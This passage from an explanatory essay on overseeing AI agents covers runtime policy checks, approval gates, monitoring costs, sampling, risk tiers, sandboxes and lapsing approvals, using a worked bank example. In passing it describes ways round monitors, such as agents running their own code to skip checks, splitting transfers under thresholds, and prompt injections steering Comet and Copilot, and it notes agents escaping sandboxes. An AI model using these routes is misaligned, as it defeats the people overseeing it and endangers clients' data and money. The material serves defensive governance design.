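In these terms, ordinary access control depends only on A and the type of s, so the agent either may send email or may not. A policy that also uses P can treat the same email differently depending on what came before. Suppose the bank grades the sensitivity of its data from 0 to 5, and the applicant's file is a 4. An example policy in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* scores any external transfer as the highest grade of data the agent has accessed so far, divided by the top grade. The email scores 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. If the agent had read only the bank's published interest rates, at grade 0, an identical email would score 0. The software can store the highest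 grade and update it after each step, so it doesn't have to reread the whole path.

This rule is crude because it doesn't account for the email's content. A routine letter to the applicant would also score 0.8, and the bank's agents write such letters all day. The bank would have to refine the rule, perhaps by exempting letters to the person the file is about, or accept a high false-alarm rate.

The shared record Σ is meant to detect violations that involve more than one agent. Kaptein and colleagues imagine a financial firm that must keep its advisory business separate from its trading. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Neither exceeds its own permissions, so the system can detect the problem only if it has a record of what both have done.

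When several policies apply, the system combines their values as v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…. If the violations are independent, v is the probability that the action breaks at least one policy. Ten policies with values of 0.1 each produce a v of 0.65, so a firm with many policies could block an action that is unlikely to break any particular one. Kaptein and colleagues list this among their unsolved problems.

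Depending on v, the system allows the action, pauses the agent, or blocks the action and ends the task. During a pause, it can give the agent a hint or ask a person to approve the action. Blocking every action would prevent all violations but also all useful work, so the firm sets a limit on the violations it expects to tolerate and tries to get as much work done as possible within that limit.

A policy in this scheme can still require human approval. For a high-risk agent, a policy could refuse every outside email until P contains a person's approval. Kaptein and colleagues reject approval only as the whole control system, calling it "unscalable" on its own. It is also incomplete, because the violation may already have happened by the time the agent reaches the point of approval, and an attacker can lead the agent there through a series of innocent-looking steps.

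Three of their eight example policies can run before the task starts. These check that the agent's definition hasn't changed, that its documentation is complete, and that it is running during permitted hours. Their argument that runtime checks are necessary therefore still includes pre-deployment approval, which avoids repeating quick checks at every step.

### Stopping an action or reporting it

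A system can apply these policies before each action or afterwards. Intercepting the bank's email keeps the client's data inside, while reading the logs an hour later can raise an alarm only after the recipient has the email. Kaptein and colleagues regard interception as the goal and later detection as a fallback, for example when a company rents agents from another firm that supplies logs but no way to intervene. According to Joshi and colleagues, the American cybersecurity agencies CISA and NSA and their allied counterparts also recommend checking policy every time an agent uses a tool instead of only at startup.

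Interception works only if every action has to pass through the check. An agent that can write and run its own code might contact the email system directly. It could also put a hundred operations into one script, which the check would treat as a single step. Kaptein and colleagues treat this as a limit on where their method applies, and recommend confining such agents to a closed environment or preventing them from running code.

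The case against approval is a case for having software make most approvals, since an automatic check before each action is still a form of approval. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that if a person had to monitor an agent during each action, the agent would lose the autonomy that makes it useful. People therefore have to exercise control before the action, by setting instructions and limits, and after it, by inspecting the results. Approving limits for a whole class of tasks takes far less time than approving each task, but the person has to foresee more.

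### Agents that exist for one task

If an agent instance lasts only a few minutes, there is no time for someone to fill in a form first. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that if a person must register each agent before it runs, people will either skip the step or find it so slow that they run their agents outside the control. In SC Media's *Black Hat* (2026), Dwayne McDaniel of the security company GitGuardian compares agents to cloud servers. Companies used to name each server and look after it, he says, but now they routinely create and delete them. He thinks agents should be just as disposable.

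This is a good argument against approving each instance, but it doesn't apply to approving types of agent, however briefly each instance runs. The argument is stronger when agents create other agents. If one agent starts ten more, as in Mavračić's example, and writes their instructions itself, no reviewer has seen the design of those ten.

Tallam proposes letting each agent pass on only part of its authority. A person delegates to one agent, which delegates to another, and the last agent in the chain can do only what every earlier one was allowed to do. Approving the first agent therefore limits what all later agents in the chain can do, including those that nobody foresaw.

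### The five parts of runtime governance

Oswal and Cadeddu divide the work of controlling agents in use into five parts:

- Discovery finds out which agents exist and what they are trying to do.
- Identity establishes which agent is making a request.
- Governance decides whether the agent may take an action, before the action has any effect.
- Attestation records what happened in a form that outsiders can check.
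- Supply chain tracks what the agent consists of and whether that has changed.

They argue that none of the five can replace another. For instance, the system can identify and authorise only agents that come forward, so it needs discovery to find the rest.

Suppose the bank's agent tries to refund a fee, and nobody has written a rule about refunds. The system refuses because it blocks any action that no rule permits. It also records the attempt, so an operator can see that agents are trying to make refunds and decide whether to allow them. The record contains the names of the refund's parameters but not their values, since nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep. A person still approves each new kind of action, but there are far fewer kinds of action than individual actions.

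The system identifies a running program without a registration form. It observes properties that the program can't choose for itself, such as where it runs, and issues a credential that expires within minutes. For attestation, the system signs each decision and links it to the previous ones. A customer can verify the record with a separate tool, without the vendor's help. Someone who controlled both the database and the signing keys could still rewrite the record, and only a person with an earlier copy could prove it.

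The supply-chain part is not yet connected to the system that authorises actions, and the code scanner meant to find unknown agents exists but nothing runs it. Oswal and Cadeddu also report that a component meant to verify records verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready, so an oversight system, like an agent, can evidently fail without showing it. They don't recommend the full design for everyone, and consider checks inside the agent's own program sufficient if the agent has a small, fixed set of actions, works only within one organisation and never has to convince an outsider of what it did.

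### Fast software and small tests

Simple rules run quickly in published tests. In preliminary measurements on one machine, Joshi and colleagues' prototype reached a decision in under 10 milliseconds. At that speed, about four such systems could handle the 370 decisions a second that Anthropic's monitor analyses. Tallam's core software takes a few millionths of a second. So volume is not much of an obstacle for automated rules, although a model that has to interpret an agent's intentions would be slower.

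Much less is known about whether the rules catch dangerous sequences in real work. *Securing Agentic AI* sets out research problems, and neither it nor *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* contains experiments. The second paper's scores are supposed to be probabilities, but nobody has enough records of real violations to calibrate them. In the product from Kyvvu, the company where Kaptein and Khan work, the scores indicate only how serious a concern is. Tallam has not tested the full design on a benchmark with live agents.

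*VeriWeave Govern* (2026) reports a larger test, with 60,000 cases from health care, finance and other fields. A program generated all the cases and their correct answers. Such a test can show whether a system applies its rules properly to situations its designers thought of, but the argument for runtime oversight is largely about unforeseen ones.

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) come closer to real use in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. They ran agents on four models against imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work and support requests. Some of their attacks adapted to the agents' responses. But they left out human approval and any policy that depends on timing or on totals across several actions, which the hospital example would need. So the logical case for judging whole sequences is much better established than the performance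 of any system that does it.

### Showing oversight for each action

Some advocates think European law already requires records of this kind. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Article 14 at runtime*, a private opinion posted in 2026 on the European Commission's Futurium forum, argues that because agents act one tool call at a time, a deployer can demonstrate effective oversight only action by action. An agent with permission to read, export and delete data could pass every test before deployment and still use the three permissions in turn to steal the data and remove the traces.

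Under this reading, the deployer would need a decision and a reason for every consequential action, and a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The system would also have to report the uncertainty in each risk estimate. If the estimate is 0.4, a deployer might send the action to a person when the risk could be anywhere between 0.15 and 0.85, but not when it probably lies between 0.35 and 0.45. The thresholds would need regular adjustment as tools and users change.

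In the comments, Remy Wehrung objects that the more basic question is why anyone gave the agent those three permissions together. He compares the proposal to regulating a bank by reviewing every keystroke of its employees. Henri Sirkkavaara, who defends the post and points readers to an open-source tool called Vaara, replies that banks do score every transaction and send a small fraction to people for review. He adds that without a record of what the agent did, outsiders have only the deployer's word that the permissions were justified.

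Sirkkavaara makes the stronger argument about the banking comparison, but Wehrung's question still needs an answer, which only a review of the deployment can provide. The legal claim is also less certain than the practical one. The post acknowledges that the Act prescribes no technical design. According to the post, the largest uncertainty that deployers report is whether the bodies that assess compliance want to see records for each action, each session or each day.

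## The case that runtime oversight needs its own rules and resources

Checking every action takes logs, computing power and people to read the alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that regulators and developers now rely on real-time monitoring that nobody has yet built at the scale they assume. Google DeepMind, which published a plan in June for monitoring its internal agents, expects to need "increasingly costly measures". In March, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

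Srikumar and Nguyen are right that the tools are immature, but most companies that run agents have some. *Everyone Bought AI Observability. Nobody Owns Agent Behavior* cites a survey by LangChain, which sells monitoring tools, in which 94% of teams with agents in production had some form of observability, the industry's word for recording enough about software to explain its behaviour. But when Cisco's Splunk, which also sells monitoring tools, surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering staff in ten countries, 56% could not measure things like the quality of a model's responses, according to IT-Online's *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) reports that about half said their tools weren't built to monitor AI.

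Srikumar works at Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by technology companies, civil society groups and universities. Its 2025 report *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, whose authors include staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, warned that monitoring agents could cost about as much as deploying them. The organization's later report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, found that the frameworks developers use to build agents do not consistently generate the records companies need.

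### One application, three logs

The vendor's software can record each of the twenty actions in an application to the bank as a span, or timed step, and give all twenty the same trace identifier. According to *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), current platforms record tool calls, the model's input and output text, and how long each step takes. Developers can add the agent's reasoning, but each records it differently, which the paper compares to keeping customers' addresses in free-text notes. The bank could read why the agent refused one applicant, but would struggle to compare its reasons across 3,000 applicants.

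Srikumar and Nguyen call logging everything impractical but give no figure, and for this bank the storage would probably cost little. An agent's software often sends the model the whole history of the task at every call. If each action adds 10 kilobytes of text, a log of the full input to an application's twenty calls takes 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 2,100 kilobytes, while a log of only the new text takes 200. At 3,000 applications a day, the full log would grow by 6.3 gigabytes daily and the shorter one by 0.6, and a memory stick could hold either day's log.

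Searching and analysing the data probably costs more than storing it. In the Splunk survey, 57% of respondents said telemetry, the data systems send about their own operation, cost more than the infrastructure it monitored. Help Net Security reports that half had received a surprise telemetry bill this year. Those answers cover all of a company's IT, so they don't show how much agents add to the cost.

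The record is also split between the bank, the vendor and the laboratory, and joining logs takes work even inside one system. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes five agents that each write their own log, so following a request means joining the logs of every agent it reached. Passing a trace identifier from agent to agent would make this easier, but the bank would need both the vendor and the laboratory to agree to pass it on. PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* warns that without shared identifiers, each platform records its own piece and no system captures the whole chain.

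Some platforms keep few records. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that Agentverse, which hosts agents, keeps only recent log entries, discards older ones as new ones arrive, and offers no structured search. If an applicant complained months later, a bank that relied on such a platform would probably find no relevant log entries.

### What the check adds to the computing bill

An automated check uses computing power each time it runs. The best-documented figures are for Anthropic's classifiers, models that screen conversations for content such as help with making weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that the first version added 23.7% to the computing power needed and that its successor adds roughly 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) puts the successor's overhead at 3.5% of the first version's, or about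 0.8%, which is consistent with that estimate.

Both percentages are estimates. For the first version, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated the added computation from the lengths of 1,000 randomly chosen exchanges between users and the model. The 1% figure assumes Claude Opus 4.0's traffic.

The saving comes from running a light check on everything and a costly one on whatever looks suspicious. The average cost per exchange is

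cost = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the light check, c₂ the cost of the costly one, and e the share of exchanges that the light check passes on. In an intermediate version, the light check cost a third as much as the costly one and passed on about 10% of exchanges. If c₂ is 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, so the light check accounted for 77% of the bill. Cunningham and colleagues then replaced it with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the model computes anyway while it writes. That cut c₁ almost to zero. The probe passed on 5.5% of exchanges, so the total fell to about 0.055, an eighth of what it had been.

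Sending fewer cases on for further checking saves money but can let more harmful ones through. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) measured this for filters that look for hate speech, personal data and similar content. On four of five datasets, the share of cases the filters sent on barely affected their overall score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites several studies in which a probe backed by a larger model kept most of that model's performance and cost little more than the probe alone.

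The bank cannot simply copy Anthropic's method. The bank and the vendor buy the model as a service, and only the company that runs it can read its internal numbers. The classifiers also look for dangerous content, whereas the bank needs to know whether an account should be opened. Having a second model judge every step of an agent costs more than the agent itself, according to *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026). The paper tested far cheaper monitors, which take microseconds per step and learn only from runs that went well. These monitors caught 71% of failures when the allowed false-alarm rate was set at 5%.

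If the bank spends 50 cents on computing for each application, or $1,500 on its busy Monday, the checks would add roughly the following:

| Check | Added computing cost | Added cost on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on everything, costly classifier on the suspicious share | about 1% | $15 |
| Anthropic's first classifiers | 23.7% | $356 |
| Second model judging every step | more than 100% | more than $1,500 |

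An overhead of 20% stays at 20% of the bill even when a bank takes on thousands of clients a day, although Srikumar and Nguyen write that it "quickly compounds" at that scale. Doubling the computing cost of an application would add 50 cents, which pays for 45 seconds of work by someone who costs the bank $40 an hour. Computing is therefore a minor obstacle compared with staff time for agents that do valuable work, though it matters more for agents that do cheap tasks in huge numbers.

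### Who reads the alerts

A check with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 150 honest applicants on the bank's Monday, and clearing them at ten minutes each would take 25 hours. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that the reviewer also needs to know the field. The reviewer has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgement about an applicant or discriminated against them, and skill at sorting security alerts doesn't qualify a person to do that.

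Some companies already assign skilled staff to this work. At Virgin Atlantic, engineers assess an AI concierge's responses for accuracy, tone and appropriateness, effectively reviewing each customer's turn in the conversation, according to Computer Weekly's *Why AI is forcing enterprises to rethink observability*. This may be affordable for one customer-facing product, but it would be much harder for a company whose agents take 60,000 actions a day.

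Srikumar and Nguyen use security operations centres, where analysts watch a company's networks for intrusions, to show what happens when there are more alerts than staff can handle. They write that 71% of the professionals there experience burnout. The figure probably comes from a survey by Tines, which sells automation software to such teams. Of the 468 full-time analysts surveyed, all at companies with at least 500 employees, 71% reported "some level of burnout", which could include quite mild cases. Tines' *Voice of the SOC 2023* (2023) dates that survey to 2022 and indicates that it covered only the United States. The survey is therefore about four years old, and it was not about overseeing AI agents.

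Later surveys also found high rates of burnout. Tines (2023) reported 63%, this time including managers and Europeans, and its latest survey found 76% among 1,813 IT and security staff, according to Security Boulevard's *Survey*. Sophos' *Report addressing cybersecurity burnout in 2025* (2025) also reported 76%, but counted anyone who had felt burnt out or fatigued even occasionally. The groups and questions differ too much to show a trend, and the percentages don't measure how many alerts tired analysts miss. A more useful finding, from the security company Vectra and cited in IBM's *Observabilitas di Era Agentik*, is that the average security team receives 4,500 alerts a day and can respond to about a third of them.

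An alert also has to reach someone responsible for acting on it. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* reports that 38% of respondents to the Splunk survey said their organisation had no clearly defined owner for monitoring AI, and 42% said their main difficulty was that a different team was responsible. Help Net Security gives the example of an agent stuck in a loop that calls an internal system thousands of times a minute. Engineers would see a performance fault, while the security team would see something like an attack.

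### Rules for the monitoring system

The bank's complete log would put the identity documents, incomes and credit histories of 3,000 people in one place, where they could attract thieves and curious employees. Srikumar and Nguyen therefore want any shared log format to specify from the start what a log contains, who may read it and how long a company keeps it.

*EffGen* (2026) describes an agent-building framework that strips access keys and other known patterns from each log entry before sending it on. Such a filter can recognise a key by its form, but it would probably miss an applicant's explanation that an illness caused their debts. Recording only the names of fields, as Oswal and Cadeddu's system does when it refuses an unfamiliar action, protects far more, but a reviewer then can't tell whether the agent misread the applicant's income. The bank could compromise by keeping a minimal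 record of every action for years and a detailed one for a few weeks. Staff would need to state a reason to open the detailed record, and the system would log their access.

The check needs regular tests because it can fail unnoticed, like the component that verified nothing for fifty days. Partnership on AI warns that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm its operators or miss critical failures. The bank could plant fake dangerous applications and count how many get through. If the check stops all n, the bank can be about 95% confident that the miss rate is below 3/n. It would therefore need 300 planted cases to show a miss rate under 1%, and a new set whenever the model or the check changed. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of danger the bank had thought to plant.

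Someone must also have the authority to stop the agents. Suppose the vendor's check shows at two in the morning that forty new accounts share an address. The vendor may have no right to stop the bank's service, and the bank's night staff may not dare to. The laboratory could cut off the vendor's access to the model, but that might also stop other customers' agents. The bank should decide in advance who can stop one instance, who can stop all of them and who can start them again. Pausing one application does little damage, so the bank could leave that to software. Stopping all 3,000 is a bigger decision that a named person on duty should probably make.

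When a reviewer overrules the check, the system should record who did so and why. If staff release 148 of 150 blocked applications, either the check is too strict or the staff have stopped reading the applications. To find out which, the bank needs the staff's reasons and the later history of those accounts. These records would also matter in any dispute over who is responsible for a loss.

### Borrowing from network security

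Srikumar and Nguyen recommend sampling and risk tiers, two practices from network security, and don't expect companies to monitor everything equally. For the longer term, they suggest a shared log format.

Sampling keeps only part of the record. A company using NetFlow, a protocol for recording network traffic, might log one packet (a small unit of data) in every thousand. If a harmful episode has k events and the log keeps a random share r of all events, the chance that at least one of the k appears is 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ. At a rate of one in a thousand, an agent that sends 10,000 requests in a loop will almost certainly show up. The chance of catching at least one of forty fraudulent account openings is 4%, and the chance of catching a single leaked email is 0.1%. Even if the email did appear, it would look harmless without the steps that came before it. The bank could sample whole applications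 instead, but at the same rate it would see only about three of its 3,000.

Sampling therefore works well for noticing floods of activity and, with enough cases, for estimating how often agents make mistakes, but it works poorly for catching a rare, serious mistake. Srikumar and Nguyen mention Anthropic's classifiers that use less compute alongside NetFlow, but Anthropic's probe examines every exchange rather than a sample. Its result supports running low-compute checks on everything, but is little evidence for logging only a fraction.

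With risk tiers, a company monitors its most dangerous deployments heavily and the rest lightly. Srikumar and Nguyen write that companies now choose what to monitor according to their engineering budgets. Partnership on AI proposes choosing by the stakes of an agent's actions, whether anyone can reverse them, and what the agent's design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. By these standards, the bank's agent belongs in a high tier because it reads financial data and sends messages that nobody can take back. An agent that summarises documents would usually belong in a low tier.

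The saving from tiers depends on how many agents are high-risk. If 10% of a company's computing goes to agents that need a second model, which doubles their computing cost, and the rest need only a check that adds 1%, the average overhead is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 1% = 10.9%. If the high-risk share is 80%, the overhead is about 80%. Tiers would help a typical office much more than a bank that uses agents mainly to handle clients' money.

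A company can also put an agent in the wrong tier. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract a user's sensitive files by sending an email. A company that looked only at the assistant's everyday tasks might well have placed it in the lowest tier. An agent's tier should therefore depend on what data it can reach and where it can send that data, and the company should reassess the tier whenever either changes.

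A shared format would make logs easier to combine. Srikumar and Nguyen want it to include which model the agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. *AgentTrace* (2026) offers one such format. Each entry has a unique identifier, a precise timestamp, the trace and span it belongs to, and a label for the kind of event. Its software can add this logging without changes to the agent's code. However, developers already have competing standards, including OpenInference and the conventions of OpenTelemetry, a widely used system for recording what software does. *Observability, Debugging & Robustness* finds no clear consensus on what a complete solution would contain. Agreeing on a format also wouldn't make the laboratory or the vendor share its logs.

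The comparison with network security is less encouraging in two ways. An agent's steps vary from run to run, which makes it harder to define normal behaviour and set an alarm for departures from it. Network security has also had decades to develop its tools, yet its analysts still leave most alerts unanswered, according to Vectra's figures.

### Sandboxes and narrow permissions

Another reply is that companies should restrict agents more tightly so that there is less to monitor. They can run an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment from which it can't reach other systems, or give it only the permissions its task requires. Srikumar and Nguyen agree that such limits matter but object that relying on them alone means assuming people can predict failures, whereas monitoring exists for the failures they can't predict.

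This objection is only partly right, because allowing an agent to do only what is on a list also prevents failures nobody thought of. In Srikumar and Nguyen's own example, instructions hidden in a web page directed Perplexity's Comet, an agent that browses the web, to the user's banking site to extract login details. If Comet had been limited to a short list of sites that included no banks, it could not have gone there, even if its developers had never heard of hidden instructions. But such a list would also keep the agent from browsing freely, which is what people want it to do.

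The bank's agent has a narrower job, so the bank could restrict it more. Suppose sixteen of the twenty actions only read or calculate, and the bank confines them to a sandbox. Only four actions per application would then affect anything outside it, so the bank would have 12,000 actions to check closely on its busy Monday instead of 60,000. The bank could also have one agent read the files and another send letters, using fixed templates and only the address on the application. The agent that reads the applicant's finances would then have no way to email them to a stranger. Partnership on AI's framework supports this approach, since it treats work in a sandbox as reversible and a fixed set of tools as a reason for less monitoring.

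Restrictions can't replace monitoring altogether. An agent that opens accounts needs permission to do so, and that permission lets it open one for a fraudster as well as for an honest applicant. Agents can also escape their sandboxes, as some did this year, so someone has to watch the boundary. Watching the boundary is much easier than judging an agent's intentions, because the bank can raise an alarm for any connection it hasn't listed.

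## The case for combining the two, and how other industries made approval scale

Even if the bank sandboxes most of its agents' work, 12,000 actions on its busy Monday still reach the outside world. That is too many for people to approve one by one, and some are too dangerous to review only in a log the next day. Many who write about agents therefore want to combine the two methods. They would approve models and types of agent before use, require a person's decision for a short list of high-stakes actions, and have software check and record the rest.

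### Who supports a combination

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends much of this in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for organisations that deploy agents. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of everything agents do "impractical at scale". It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and test it before deployment, introduce it gradually, and monitor it automatically afterwards. A person should approve high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and irreversible ones, such as deleting records, making payments or sending messages. A person should also review unusual behaviour, such as an agent picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. If no approver can be reached, the system should refuse the action.

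IMDA's list is short, but it may cover a large number of actions. The bank's agents send thousands of messages a day, and nobody can unsend them. If read literally, the guidance would return most of the 12,000 actions to human review.

The companies in IMDA's case studies sort the work more finely. Dayos, which sells business automation, scored each type of IT request it receives on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the work. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent finds the fault and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. The agent is not allowed to handle the last 10%, which include security changes. Engineers so far decide on 40% of requests, which a company with a modest number of requests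 can manage. The case study shows that the scheme is workable, but it gives no error rates, so readers can't judge how safe it is.

MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, sorts AI agents into five levels by how much they can do alone, and the level determines how an agent is approved. The lowest-level agents get a light review, while the highest-level ones need technical testing and software that enforces policy as they run.

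The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes a written authorisation for each deployment, so one agent used in two workflows would need two. Each authorisation names the owner, the permitted actions, the events that need a human checkpoint and the changes that require a new authorisation. The Forum argues for approval at this level partly because many of a company's agents may run on the same model, so a single flaw can affect all of them at once. It also warns that frequent checkpoints can turn into routine approvals, and suggests rotating the approvers and testing them with cases that have known answers.

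Signé and Yee Amezaga put more weight on monitoring in *Shaping global governance of AI agents*, an article for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. According to 虎嗅网's *从管模型到管行为* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the article, they call for checks at several points while an agent runs, along with logging, escalation, and redress for people harmed by a decision. Their proposal differs from requiring human approval at a short list of points, but the two are compatible.

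IMDA and the Forum mostly describe approvals that a deployer gives itself, but someone else has to approve the model. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes a proposal by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University. Developers of models with serious cyber capabilities would notify a regulator in confidence, assess and reduce the risks, and give different users different levels of access. Fusco prefers this to a licence. His proposal resembles the voluntary American review, and people who want a regulator with the power to refuse approval would find it too weak.

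Combining approval and oversight has wide support, but there is less agreement about who controls each part. Joshi and colleagues report that the model risk guidance US banking regulators issued in April 2026 excluded agentic AI and left each institution responsible for governing it. The bank would therefore probably have to write its own list of gated actions, and it would have a reason to keep that list short if it wanted applications processed quickly.

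### When a human decision is worth its cost

A human gate is worth having when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, d the share of harmful actions the reviewer would catch, L the loss from a harmful action and c the cost of one review. The rule has the same form as the earlier one for reviewing a model, but here the decision recurs thousands of times a day.

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer catches half of the harmful ones, and each review costs $2 (three minutes of a person who costs $40 an hour). Catching one harmful action then costs an average of $2 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.5) = $40,000, so review is worth its cost only if a harmful action would cause a larger loss than that. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, a rate that one study measured, the threshold rises to about $147,000. Reviewing all 12,000 of Monday's outward actions would cost $24,000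 and catch, on average, 0.6 of the 1.2 harmful ones.

An automated check that selects cases for the reviewer changes the result far more than a better reviewer could. Suppose 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful, and the check flags 1% of all actions, including 90% of the harmful ones. The chance that a flagged action is harmful is then 90 in 10,000.

| What the person reviews | Chance that a reviewed action is harmful | Share the reviewer catches | Loss that justifies a $2 review |
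|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 0.01% | 50% | $40,000 |
| Every action | 0.01% | 13.6% | about $147,000 |
| 1% flagged by a good check | 0.9% | 50% | about $444 |
| 1% flagged by a poor check | 0.1% | 50% | $4,000 |

With the good check, the bank spends $240 on 120 reviews and catches 0.54 harmful actions instead of 0.6. This is the best argument for combining the methods, but it depends on how good the check is. With the poor check in the last row, reviews still look like good value at $4,000 per harmful action caught, even though the check finds only 10% of harmful actions and the rest go through unseen. For actions that could cause very large losses, the bank should therefore keep a gate that doesn't depend on the check.

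The values of d and L are smaller than they first appear. L should cover only the loss that remains after the bank has reversed what it can, so a payment it can recall counts for less than a leaked file. d should count only harmful actions that the software would have let through, because a reviewer adds nothing by stopping what the software would have blocked anyway. Reviewers also refuse some harmless actions. If they do so in 1% of reviews and each refusal costs $50 in delay and annoyance, the average review costs 50 cents more and the first threshold rises from $40,000 to $50,000.

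The catch rate, d, also falls as the list gets longer, because of approval fatigue. If the bank doubles the number of requests and d falls by half, the reviewers catch no more than before and cost twice as much. They may catch less, since the bank presumably required approval for its riskiest actions first. A manager who adds a harmless-looking item to the list therefore makes reviewers less likely to catch bad requests for the other items.

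The probability p is the hardest value to estimate. The bank can count ordinary mistakes, but an attacker learns where the gates are before choosing what to do. If transfers above $40,000 need a person's approval, a thief will try several of $39,000, so the software has to add up what an agent has already sent.

There is also an option between requiring approval for an action and only logging it. In Joshi and colleagues' design, permission can come with an obligation. For example, an agent may install software but must then notify the head of security, and a separate component raises an alarm if the notice doesn't arrive by a deadline. This may be the sensible choice when an action could lose a few thousand dollars, because a person looks at it soon afterwards and the agent doesn't have to wait.

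### Approvals that lapse

An action can be safe when a person approves it and dangerous an hour later. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent handling insurance claims that may approve those below $5,000 without a senior employee. It approves a claim for $4,800, but before the money goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but it should no longer authorise the payment.

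In this design, the system stores each approval with every fact and rule it relied on. New information goes into a log that nobody can rewrite. If an entry changes one of the stored facts, the approval lapses and the system decides again; unrelated entries don't affect it. A lapsed approval stays lapsed even if the figure later returns to $4,800, because something evidently happened in between. Just before the payment, the software that holds the payment credentials checks again that the approval is current.

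Bhadane and colleagues tested the design by replaying 42 scripted cases without a live agent. Of these, 27 contained a failure and 15 were clean. They compared their system with one that checked each proposal only once. In 15 cases, an approval became invalid after it was given. The simpler system acted on all 15 approvals. The new system held 14 of the actions and had to compensate for the last, where the facts changed after the action had gone out but before it took effect. Both systems caught the eight failures that were already visible when the agent made its proposal.

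However, the new system gave people more work, sending them 14 of 43 proposed actions, compared with 5 for the simpler one. It also held one clean case because the amount had changed, even though it stayed within the same limit.

The replay shows that the rules work as written. Bhadane and colleagues wrote both the cases and the correct answers, and they deliberately compared the rules with a system that could not re-check anything. They acknowledge that testing the current amount against the policy just before payment could catch many of the same changes. Two of the four authors have addresses at runctrl.ai, which appears to sell such controls. The replay gives no evidence about how often approvals go stale in real companies or whether staff could handle the extra cases.

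The bank has to choose these facts carefully, because an approval that should lapse will survive if a relevant fact is left out, and approvals will lapse constantly if every fact is included. In a second test with no stale approvals, a version that reacted to any change in the file reopened decisions 74 times, while the selective version reopened none.

How much a bank gains from approvals that lapse depends on how long it relies on each one. Suppose an approval depends on five facts, each with a 1% chance of changing on any day. The chance that at least one changes over t days is 1 − 0.99⁵ᵗ. That is about 1 in 5,700 for an account that opens five minutes after approval, 39% for a loan that waits ten days, and 99% for a permission to deploy an agent that runs for three months. Approvals that lapse would therefore help little with the bank's new accounts, but a lot with its loans and with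 the decision to use the agent at all.

Some companies use simpler expiry rules. In Tencent's coding agent, described by IMDA, a user's permission to edit files ends with the session. Permission to run a particular command can be permanent for a project, but the user must approve it again if a later version of the command looks suspicious. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, has its human resources director sign a new permission before each monthly payroll. The permission sets which records the agent may use and the most it may transfer, and hardware blocks anything beyond that.

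### Medical software: approving changes in advance

A company that makes software for reading scans may want to retrain it every few months, and a new FDA review each time would slow the company down badly. In December 2022 Congress amended medical device law to allow another route, which the FDA explained in its December 2024 guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*.

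The FDA approves the device once, together with a plan for changing it. The plan lists the intended changes, sets out how the company will collect data, retrain and test, and assesses the risks. If a version with a listed change passes the agreed tests, the company can release it without asking the FDA again. A change outside the plan generally needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. After release, the company must keep records for inspectors and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions.

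An FDA discussion paper from 2019 gives an example of how narrow such a plan can be. Software in an intensive care unit raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain it to produce fewer false alarms without missing more real cases. If the maker finds that the software can also predict instability fifteen minutes ahead, the plan doesn't cover adding that claim.

The FDA reached this arrangement after a broader one failed. In 2017 it began a pilot with nine companies, including Apple and Roche, in which it would assess each developer's general quality and then review its products more lightly. In its final report in September 2022, the agency concluded that the approach was not practical under its existing legal powers. That conclusion is relevant to proposals to license AI laboratories rather than models. One weakness of the change plans is that the company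 runs the tests itself. If the agreed test misses some kind of error, every new version can pass with that error in it. The plans are also too recent to have much of a safety record.

The comparison works for an agent with a narrow job. The bank could approve a plan that lets the vendor switch models if the new one does at least as well on 2,000 past applications and gains no new tools or permissions. The comparison fails for an agent that does whatever a user asks. Testers can compare the intensive care software's one output with what happened to the patient, but nobody can write correct answers for every errand an agent might run. The maker of a medical device also controls changes to it, whereas the bank's agent can change because someone else edited a tool.

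### Drones: a map instead of a queue

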